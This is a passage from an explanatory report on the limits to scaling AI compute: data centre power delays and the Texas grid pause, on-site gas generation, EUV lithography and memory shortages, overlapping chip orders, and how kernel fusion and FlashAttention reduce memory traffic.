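Sightline Climate's estimate of data center delays changed as others reported it. The original estimate covered the whole world and predicted only delays. Bloomberg applied Sightline's data to the US, where about 12 GW was due, and Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, then wrote of delays "or outright cancellations". Capacity could still grow quickly despite the predicted delays. Nearly 6 GW came online in 2025, a record, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) quotes a Sightline analyst who expected 2026 to beat it. If only half of the 16 GW due in 2026 arrived on time, that would still be a third more than was added in 2025.

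Knuhtsen and colleagues, who also work for SemiAnalysis, reject the estimate altogether. Their satellite images show more than 5 GW under construction at just two companies, and they think Sightline Climate's list is full of projects that were never credible. One of their examples is Data City, a 5 GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Its developer's website contains little more than a contact button. Their own forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by about 1% for data centres that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones. A stable forecast can still be wrong, so completed buildings will be a better test.

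Many data centres are late for reasons other than a lack of electricity. DataOne, a developer working for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, planned to finish a 50 MW building in four months but needed ten or eleven, because suppliers were late and the mechanical and electrical equipment took longer to install than expected. Core Scientific missed its dates in Denton, Texas, because of trouble with permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia servers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, September 2026) also lists local opposition and shortages of skilled labour, and cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60% of planned capacity will come online. Counts of late projects therefore overstate the delay due to power.

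### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres in the connection queue of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large customers, and stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on. Requests had reached an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Texas's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

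DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported that Abbott issued a second order on 21 September, telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. The order also affected companies that planned to avoid the grid, because the same regulator issues the air permits for their gas generators.

ERCOT's sorting of the queue in September showed that little of it was firm. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT excluded 373 projects (302 GW) from Batch Zero and provisionally put 204 projects (66 GW) in the top tier and 158 (128 GW) in the second. Even the top tier equals nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand, so removing speculative requests would shorten the queue but still leave the grid too small.

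The environmental regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November, which some reports took as the end of the freeze. But National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's audit was due on 10 December. By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that the energy analysts Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November elections. In Northern Virginia, Loudoun County's board had voted in September to pause new applications.

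### Epoch AI's case for a weaker limit

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025), published before most of these events, argues that the US built little generating capacity for decades because demand for electricity grew little. A shortage would have raised real electricity prices, but they stayed roughly flat for twenty years. Epoch AI expects AI data centres in the US to need 30 to 80 GW by 2030 and tests its case on 100 GW, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much in four or five years would require growth of 2 to 3% a year, a rate the US last achieved around the 1980s.

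GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW of gas turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, while Siemens Energy plans 22 GW a year until 2027 and more than 30 GW by 2028. Epoch AI puts their combined worldwide output until 2030 at over 200 GW. US customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If they bought the same shares of the turbines built from 2026 to 2030, they would get roughly 70 GW. Epoch AI also points to older forecasts of more than 100 GW of new gas capacity in the US by 2030. Planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak demand, so they would count 100 GW of new plants as about 80 GW.

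For solar, Epoch AI assumes that installations stay at their 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, or 200 GW over five years. It divides this by five, because the sun may not be shining when demand peaks, and gets 40 GW. By this estimate, gas and solar together supply 120 GW that planners can count on, against the 100 GW that AI needs. Epoch AI adds at least 76 GW of spare grid capacity that, according to one study, data centres could use if they briefly cut their demand at peaks.

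Without that last item the margin is thin, because homes and factories will want some of the new supply. Epoch AI accepts this but argues that AI companies can outbid other buyers. SemiAnalysis forecasts a much tighter supply. It expects accredited supply for all customers to grow by 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade, while the data centre capacity that companies add each year rises from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If demand grows that fast, Epoch AI's 120 GW will fall far short. Epoch AI mentions a higher estimate of demand, about 250 GW by 2030, but doubts it, so it disagrees with SemiAnalysis as much about demand as about supply.

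Epoch AI also argues that companies can afford expensive power, because chips in the most advanced data centres cost roughly ten times as much as power. If chips cost 10 units and power costs 1, tripling the price of power raises their combined cost from 11 to 13, or by 18%. Epoch AI concludes that companies will pay more to get power sooner and that power shortages will probably delay projects by months, "but not years". This assumes that suppliers can provide power sooner at a higher price, which buyers have been testing in 2026.

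### Orders and working plants

Many of those buyers have turned to behind-the-meter power, which is generated at the data centre, on the customer's side of the utility meter. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 to 12 billion per gigawatt a year, so the plant costs about half a year's revenue. For companies that sell access to their own models, Holbrook and colleagues put annual revenue at up to $100 billion per gigawatt. At the top of that range, the plant would cost less than three weeks' revenue. On either estimate, Epoch AI was right that buyers would pay.

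In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues compared the main machines:

| Machine | Output per unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

By September 2026, turbine makers had no free slots until after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and buyers were turning to reciprocating engines. These work like car engines and need fewer special alloys than turbines, so their manufacturers can expand more easily. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and its competitor INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Higher spending has therefore produced more machines, as Epoch AI predicted,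 though mostly from companies that its calculations didn't include.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for behind-the-meter equipment for AI, about 20 GW of which customers placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. By the end of the year, they expect such plants to power about 3 GW of computing equipment in the US. Thomas counts projects instead of orders, using permits, company filings and satellite images. He found 59 in mid-2026:

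| Status of the power plant | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

The two totals are not directly comparable, because a developer can order generators before a project has a site, and a project can become public before anyone orders its generators. In both, though, only a few per cent of the capacity is running. xAI owns three-quarters of the operating capacity in Thomas's table. Thomas expects between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects stay on schedule.

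### What holds up on-site plants

Leaving the grid replaces one set of delays with another. Lenders want the developer to have a customer on a long contract, customers want a credible date, and the developer cannot offer a date without paying deposits on equipment. Holbrook and colleagues find that the companies that solved this problem early either paid for the plant themselves, as xAI did, or sold the data centre and its power together. On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, often the same types that the data centre uses, so developers still have to wait for that equipment.

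Air permits depend on how much a plant would emit if it ran at full output all year. Under US federal rules, a simple gas plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant has to go through a full review, which can add years. At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 250 MW plant comes to

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 tonnes, or 241 US tons

A gigawatt campus with the same equipment would emit almost four times the limit. The limit is lower in areas with poor air, and is 25 tons around Dallas and Houston. Developers therefore choose their state carefully. xAI built its second Memphis data centre in Tennessee and put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court.

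Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has had trouble securing power. In November 2025 the developer applied for two gas plants, each with an emissions cap just under 250 tons. The state received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 the developer replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and emit about 92% less nitrogen oxides. Fuel cells still need gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court suspended the permit proceedings. The public schedule had the campus operating by the end of 2026. In June SemiAnalysis moved the first power to 2029, but in September it expected the first gas in spring 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Its forecasts for single sites seem able to change by a year or more within a few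 months.

Workers are scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimates that US data centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the country has only 10,200. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, who are also needed for the adjacent data centre.

A plant without a grid connection also has to handle swings in the AI load by itself. At xAI's first Memphis data centre, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells may not trip ordinary breakers in a short circuit, because they deliver at most about twice their normal current, while turbines and engines deliver five to ten times theirs. A solar and battery site that Crusoe and Redwood Materials run in Nevada was available 99.2% of the time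 over seven months, even with the grid as backup. At that rate it would be down for about 70 hours a year, against six for the average US grid connection. Some customers accept that much downtime. Meta, for example, designs many of its AI data centres for about 99% availability.

Many owners plan to join the grid later and keep their generators as backup. Texas has drawn up rules for sites that rely only partly on the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW site could agree never to take more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself. ERCOT says this does not speed up the connection, but it lets more of the site run before new lines are ready.

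Epoch AI predicted delays of months rather than years, and this has held for companies that could pay in advance and found a cooperative state. xAI brought in mobile generators in June 2024 and switched on its first chips in Memphis that September. Project Jupiter, though well funded, will get full power at least a year and a half late, even on the more optimistic forecast. Developers who need a new grid connection in Northern Virginia can wait several years longer.

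## Chip fabrication, packaging and memory supply

A data centre with enough power still needs accelerators, and the factories that make them take longer to build than the data centre. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build and a data centre takes less than one. Amazon has finished some data centres in eight months. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind several of the power forecasts above. He expects chips to replace power as the main limit on AI, and the shortage to centre on the machines that print chips by 2028 or 2029.

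An accelerator combines logic chips, which do the arithmetic, with the memory chips in its HBM stacks. Fabs make the two kinds on separate wafers, and a packaging plant joins them. For one gigawatt of data centre capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips, Patel estimates that manufacturers need:

- about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic
- about 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic
- about 170,000 wafers of DRAM

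The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, with lower numbers for newer ones. DRAM is the working memory in phones and computers, and HBM stacks consist of DRAM chips. An AI data centre requires nearly three times as many memory wafers as logic wafers.

### Printing the circuits

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel run the most advanced logic fabs, according to RCR Wireless' *The compute industrial complex*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips that other companies design. Its customers include Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

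A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating through a mask, which works like a stencil, and other machines add or remove material to match the pattern. A wafer of 3-nanometre chips goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. About 20 of these use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer lines than the light used in older machines.

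The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's EUV machines. Inside each one, a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times, and the last pulse makes the tin give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. By Patel's count, about 18 mirrors guide this light to the wafer. The mask and the wafer sit on separate stages that move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times gravity. Each new layer must still line up with the last to within about 3 nanometres.

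ASML cannot increase production much by hiring more people to assemble machines, because its suppliers have to expand too. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes most of the optics. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and new employees need a long time to learn it. ASML also has to assemble and test each machine in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer, and reassemble and retest it there, which takes many months.

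ASML nevertheless plans to expand faster than Patel expected. In March he put its output at about 70 EUV machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and thought that even an aggressive expansion would bring it to only a little over 100 a year by 2030. In July ASML (2026) announced capacity for about 65 machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, or about 85. It was also considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110, two years ahead of Patel's estimate. It shipped 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML can expand this much within its existing buildings, according to a summary in Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

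In October ASML said its planned output of machines for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was trying to expand further in 2028. Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML also sells a newer type of machine, High NA, which prints even finer patterns. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel has started to use it for some of its processors. But TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030 or 2031, so it will probably have little effect on accelerator production before then.

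Software can ease part of a fab's shortage of EUV machines without new equipment. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers per hour. In an interview about its July results, ASML (2026) said that many of these upgrades are mainly software and raise output immediately, with little downtime. ASML's business with installed machines, which includes repairs and maintenance, brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than it had forecast. Tom's Hardware attributes this largely to demand for upgrades.

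### Clean rooms and yields

Patel thinks that in 2026 and 2027 the shortage of clean rooms is worse than the shortage of EUV machines. A clean room is the part of a fab that holds the wafers, and its ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Patel estimates two to three years for a fab, while Epoch AI estimates four to five. Part of the difference is probably that a finished building still needs machines and a working process before it can produce chips in volume.

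Getting a manufacturing process to work depends mostly on experience. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, by finding and removing faults among thousands of steps. Even after ASML had EUV lithography working in the early 2010s, it took another five to seven years to reach mass production. Elon Musk has said he wants to build a fab that processes a million wafers a month, more than any existing fab. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but could not quickly develop a manufacturing process to use in it. Patel also thinks that even Samsung and Intel, which have decades of experience, are behind TSMC.

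An owner also cannot easily switch a fab from one product to another. Logic and DRAM need different mixes of machines, so converting a fab takes a long time. Even moving a DRAM fab to the next generation of memory requires a lot of new equipment.

The cost is large, but AI companies could afford it. TSMC invested about $100 billion over three years, according to a SemiAnalysis article that Patel's interviewer cites, and Fakti reports that Nvidia's revenue was $107.6 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Companies that want chips soon have difficulty getting them because TSMC has already promised most of its output. Patel says Google asked TSMC in late 2025 for more wafers for its TPUs, and TSMC answered that it had sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more in 2026. Nvidia had reserved capacity earlier, with orders it could not cancel. Google now has to install many Nvidia GPUs in its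 own data centres because it cannot get enough TPUs. Patel reconstructed these events from data on wafer orders, and TSMC and Google might describe them differently.

Patel also gives figures for the high rents on old chips that Nieboer took as a sign of shortage. An H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the data centre, yet some AI developers have signed two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Scarcity only partly explains these rents. An H100 can also produce more and better tokens with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4, so each hour on it is worth more.

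### Packaging and testing

Packaging places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Nvidia, Google and Amazon use TSMC's method, called CoWoS. A shortage of CoWoS capacity held back accelerator production around 2023 and 2024. Patel says packaging is much simpler than making the chips and has shorter lead times, and no longer counts it among the main limits.

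Chipmakers test parts before they join them, because one faulty part can spoil the whole package. Suppose an accelerator contains two processor chips and eight HBM stacks, and each untested part has a 99% chance of working. All ten would work in only about 90% of packages (0.99¹⁰), and each failure would waste several good, expensive parts. Chipmakers also test the finished package for damage from assembly. Larger packages are harder to make without faults because they contain more parts that can fail.

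### How HBM displaces ordinary memory

HBM costs more than ordinary memory and uses more of a wafer, but accelerators need its speed. A chip exchanges data with its memory through connections along its edge, and the edge is short. The largest single chip that a lithography machine can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres. One stack of HBM4, the kind in Nvidia's Rubin, takes up about 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and has 2,048 data lines, each of which carries about 10 billion bits a second. Its bandwidth is

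2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second

Ordinary DDR5 memory fits at most 128 lines into the same space, each carrying about 8 billion bits a second, for a total of 0.128 terabytes per second. HBM is therefore about 20 times faster for the same length of edge.

HBM is faster than ordinary DRAM, but a wafer made into HBM holds only a quarter to a third as much data. The 80 GB of HBM in one H100 takes up wafer space that could have held 240 to 320 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 20 to 27 phones with 12 GB each.

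Patel's interviewer asked why AI companies don't build slower accelerators with ordinary memory for tasks that run for hours without a user waiting. A wafer of ordinary memory holds up to four times as much data as a wafer of HBM. Patel answers that decode would be so slow that most of the chip's computing capacity would go unused, and that customers don't want slow answers. He thinks Anthropic could already charge a quarter or a fifth as much for its largest model at half the speed, but it doesn't offer this. The shortage may lead some customers to accept slower answers, particularly if the price gap grows. Software can also reduce the need for HBM by shrinking the weights and compressing the KV cache.

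### Memory prices and the end of the shortage

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They lost money on memory in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years. Then AI companies released reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Long texts need large KV caches, so demand for memory rose quickly. Patel estimates that memory prices took about a year to reflect this demand, and that the manufacturers took another three to six months to start building fabs.

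By March 2026 the price of DRAM had risen from $3 or $4 per gigabyte to about $12. For a phone with 12 GB, that adds about $100 to the cost of parts. Flash storage, which phones also need, became more expensive too. Patel expected DRAM prices to double again. He estimated that memory makes up about 30% of the largest technology companies' investment in 2026, or $180 billion of $600 billion, though some of this is Nvidia's margin on the memory it resells.

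Cheap phones are affected most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their manufacturers rarely have long contracts. SemiAnalysis expected worldwide phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. The Chinese manufacturers Xiaomi and Oppo were halving production of their cheaper models. Lower phone sales free some DRAM for AI, but proportionally less than the drop in sales, because the cheapest phones contain the least memory.

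Sam Altman of OpenAI has defended this shift, arguing in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* that people waste scarce DRAM when they keep it in home computers and use it 5% of the time. Pooling memory in data centres would put more of it to use, although the owner of a home computer may need its memory for work that a data centre can't do. OpenAI buys a great deal of memory, so Altman has an interest in making this argument.

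A memory fab takes about two years to build, so Patel expects no meaningful new clean-room space until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a company that makes older types of chip, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to produce more in existing buildings. ASML expects its sales to memory manufacturers to grow by about 75% in 2026. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's July call with a Chinese summary, the growth comes from both HBM and ordinary memory. Newer generations of DRAM also need more EUV layers.

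Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ. Patel expects the first major new fabs to arrive in late 2027 or 2028, but prices could stay high for longer while manufacturers install machines and raise yields. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that its largest customers expect demand for their chips to exceed supply through at least 2028. Micron won't give a date, but it has already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for its 2027 financial year, according to Fakti. The same article reports 379% growth in Micron's quarterly revenue, but its figures need care because it also gives the cloud company CoreWeave an impossible quarterly loss of $709 billion. All of these companies benefit when buyers expect a long shortage, because those buyers sign longer contracts at higher prices.

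### Patel's lithography ceiling

Once manufacturers have built enough clean rooms, Patel expects EUV machines to be the limit. He starts from the wafers for one gigawatt. The 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic each need about 20 EUV passes, or 1.1 million in all. The 5-nanometre logic and the DRAM bring the total to about 2 million. (The extra 900,000 passes come to about five for each of these wafers.)

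He assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

machines per gigawatt a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. If ASML adds 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, 90 in 2028, 95 in 2029 and 100 in 2030, the total reaches 685 to 735 by the end of 2030. Patel doesn't give the figures for 2028 and 2029, but his total of 700 implies something similar. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could make enough chips for 200 gigawatts of new data centres a year.

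EUV machines are cheap compared with the data centres they make possible. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, and that the 3.5 machines that help produce it cost $1.2 billion. Each machine can work for ten years or more, so the same 3.5 machines could help produce a gigawatt every year. They may cost even less than the $300 to 400 million each that Patel assumes, since ASML received €4.1 billion for 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. Chipmakers would gladly pay more to get machines sooner, but ASML has a limited number to sell.

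By the same method, the industry's 250 to 300 EUV machines in 2026 could print chips for about 74 to 89 gigawatts a year if they made nothing else. Patel expects the US to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity that year. Even if other countries add a good deal more, EUV machines should not yet be the limit, which fits his view that clean rooms are scarcer for now.

### Which assumptions carry the ceiling

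Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption changed | Gigawatts of chips per year |
|---|---|
| None (700 machines, before rounding) | 207 |
| Only machines delivered by the end of 2029 | 173–188 |
| ASML reaches 110 machines a year in 2028 and stays there | 216–231 |
| Half of the machines' time goes to other products | 103 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 414 |
| 230 wafers an hour | 635 |

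ASML's faster expansion adds little, because most of the machines in use in 2030 would exist under either plan. The speed of the machines matters far more. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and a model due in early 2027 at 260. Patel assumes 75, less than a third of the current rating, and said he was ignoring improvements in speed for simplicity. ASML's ratings are maximums, and many of the machines running in 2030 will be older and slower. But with a realistic average between 75 and 230, the ceiling could be twice as high. Patel's result depends on his figure, and he gives no measurements from working fabs to support it.

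But Patel's 200 gigawatts assumes that every machine works on AI, which leaves none for phones, computers or cars, as he acknowledges. If these took half of the machines' time, AI would get about 100 gigawatts a year, close to the 84 gigawatts of data centre capacity that SemiAnalysis forecasts companies will add in 2030. Lithography could therefore be the binding limit that year if the machines run at the speed Patel assumes and other industries keep half of their time. At twice that speed, the machines could supply well over the forecast demand.

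Manufacturers plan to stack DRAM cells vertically by the end of the decade or soon after, which would yield many more bits from each EUV pass. Even if this removed all the passes for memory, logic wafers would still need 1.1 million passes per gigawatt, so the ceiling would rise by at most about 80%. Before then, the next generations of ordinary DRAM will need more passes.

A ceiling in gigawatts is not a ceiling on computing, because newer chips can do more arithmetic per watt.

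Patel's interviewer suggested another way around the ceiling, which is to make accelerators in older 7-nanometre fabs. These can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead of EUV, as Chinese chipmakers do under export controls. ASML is shipping about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines. Patel accepts that this could happen if demand for computing is high enough, but he thinks such chips would be much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and roughly a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to move between chips and racks.

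As evidence, Patel compares two generations of Nvidia GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell performs about 20 times better when running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second, though its arithmetic is only two or three times faster. But as Patel points out, Nvidia makes both on the same generation of manufacturing process, so the comparison shows how much a designer can gain without newer fabs. This supports the interviewer's case as much as Patel's. Some of those gains would carry over to a new 7-nanometre chip, but nobody has built one that would show how many.

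### Overlapping orders

Whether the ceiling matters also depends on demand, and Altman has warned that chipmakers are overestimating OpenAI's. The fullest account is in Chinese, in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), published on 17 November. Altman said that AI companies used to have essentially one chip supplier, so anyone planning wafer capacity could estimate chip sales fairly well by asking a company like OpenAI how much it expected to need. Now there are several chipmakers, and he said many of them negotiate with their own suppliers as if OpenAI would buy everything they make. He said OpenAI could not buy that much and did not need to.

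Suppose OpenAI wants chips for 10 gigawatts and three chipmakers each plan to supply 8 gigawatts. The chipmakers' suppliers then see orders for 24 gigawatts. If memory manufacturers and ASML expand to meet those orders, more than half of the new capacity will have no buyer unless demand grows.

OpenAI's own figures for its future demand differ widely. Patel compares his ceiling with Altman's wish to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year, which would take a quarter of the chips. But Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes a memo to investors that put OpenAI's computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and projected roughly 30 gigawatts in total by 2030. That is an increase of about 28 gigawatts over five years, or less than 6 a year on average. In October 2025 OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom announced plans for up to 10 gigawatts of accelerators, and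 in August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts of infrastructure by 2030. If the two plans don't overlap, they could account for most of the increase, leaving about 6 gigawatts for other chipmakers.

Altman said the underlying demand for chips and data centres was sound, and he did not predict a collapse. AMD, another of OpenAI's suppliers, also reports more demand than it can meet and expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. Contracts that customers cannot cancel, like Nvidia's with TSMC, are firmer evidence of demand than a chipmaker's forecast. But they don't remove the risk, because a chipmaker can commit to buying wafers before it has sold the chips. Fouquet's customers expect a shortage through 2028, partly because of long-term commitments from their own customers, and outsiders cannot tell how many of these commitments are ultimately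 for the same data centres.

Fear of such a glut also helps explain the shortage. Manufacturers have lived through several booms and busts, and Patel thinks most of the supply chain still plans for less than AI companies say they need. But if fab owners wait until they are sure of demand, new capacity arrives at least two years after it, as happened with memory after 2023.

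## Kernel fusion and other ways to use installed chips better

While manufacturers build new fabs, owners can get more work out of the accelerators they already have. These chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or the next kernel to start.

Memory causes most of the waiting during decode. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, found that Nvidia's GPUs draw only 45 to 60% of their rated power in this phase. Other work also waits for data. Engineers at Huawei calculated the fastest possible time for 1,060 test cases on the company's Ascend 910B2 accelerator. As Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, report, moving data sets the limit in 63% of the cases and matrix multiplication in only 11%. (These are shares of test cases, not of running time. In a real model, a few large matrix multiplications can take up most of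 the time.)

How long a chip waits for others depends on how many share a model. Holding Llama-3.1-70B takes between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on how much memory each has. Golden and colleagues calculate that Groq's chips, which have very fast but very small memories, would be among the best for decode if exchanging data took no time, but are not once that time is included.

The wait for the next kernel matters most when each kernel is short, as in Chen's test of a small model on an H100.

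### A fusion example

Suppose a model multiplies every number in a 1 GB array by a constant, adds another constant, and replaces negative results with zero. If a separate kernel does each step, each kernel reads 1 GB from HBM and writes 1 GB back. The data move six times, which takes about 1.8 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations while the number is on the processor, and writes only the final result. The data move twice, which takes 0.6 milliseconds.

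The arithmetic takes very little time either way, so the fused version is up to three times as fast. Fusing a chain of k such steps reduces the traffic from 2k trips to 2, for a speed-up of at most k. It also replaces k kernel launches with one. Fusion does little to speed up a compute-bound step.

Compilers, the programs that translate a model's code into kernels, can fuse many simple steps automatically. But Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *FlashAttention* that fusion helps less in training. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, needs the intermediate results, so the fused kernel still has to write them to memory. Attention is also hard to fuse because its softmax step seems to need a whole row of numbers before it can produce any output. Their FlashAttention algorithm solves both problems.

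### How FlashAttention works

In attention, each token has a query as well as a key and a value. The model compares the query with the keys of other tokens, and each comparison gives a score. The softmax turns a row of scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The output is the average of the values, using these weights. A text of N tokens has N² scores. The standard method writes them all to HBM, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to multiply them by the values.

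Dao and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium, a small model, on 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, with 16 attention heads per layer. At 16 bits per number, one layer's scores take up about 2.1 GB and its queries only 0.13 GB. Most of the traffic therefore comes from the scores and weights, which are used only briefly.

FlashAttention never writes them to HBM. A single kernel splits the queries, keys and values into tiles small enough to fit in the processor's own memory, and does the following for each tile of queries:

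1. It loads a tile of keys and values and calculates their scores.
2. It finds the highest score so far in each row, subtracts it from the new scores, and takes the exponentials. The subtraction keeps the numbers from becoming too large to store.
3. If the highest score has risen, it multiplies the running sum and the running output by exp(old maximum − new maximum), so that old and new terms use the same scale.
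4. It adds the new exponentials to the running sum, and the values, multiplied by those exponentials, to the running output.
5. After the last tile, it divides the output by the sum.

(The 2022 version divided after every tile, which gives the same answer.)

For example, a query might have scores of 2 and 4 in the first tile and 3 and 6 in the second. After the first tile, the maximum is 4 and the running sum is exp(−2) + exp(0) = 1.135. The second tile raises the maximum to 6, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by exp(4 − 6) to get 0.154, then adds exp(−3) + exp(0). The result is 1.203, the same sum that a softmax over all four scores at once would give. FlashAttention is therefore exact apart from rounding, unlike earlier methods that saved time by leaving out or approximating some of the scores.

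The backward pass uses the attention weights again. FlashAttention stores only the output and the softmax totals for each row, then recalculates the attention scores and weights tile by tile from the queries and keys. This takes more arithmetic but moves much less data to and from memory.

With d numbers per query and room for M numbers on the processor, the two methods' traffic grows in proportion to:

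standard attention: N × d + N²

FlashAttention: N² × d² ÷ M

With 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory, a chip can hold about 50,000 numbers, more than ten times d² (4,096 when d = 64), so the traffic should fall roughly tenfold. On an A100, Dao and colleagues measured a fall in traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB for the forward and backward passes together. The time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, although the arithmetic increased by 13%. They proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory.

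The A100 can move 4.4 GB in less than 3 milliseconds, so memory traffic no longer accounts for most of the 7.3 milliseconds. Most changes in later versions of FlashAttention aim to reduce the remaining time.

Whole-model training sped up less than attention alone did. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with common implementations. But BERT-large, an older model that handled texts of only 512 tokens, trained 15% faster than the record in MLPerf, an industry speed contest. Attention takes a smaller share of training time when texts are short, and engineers had already tuned the record-holding code.

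### FlashAttention on current chips

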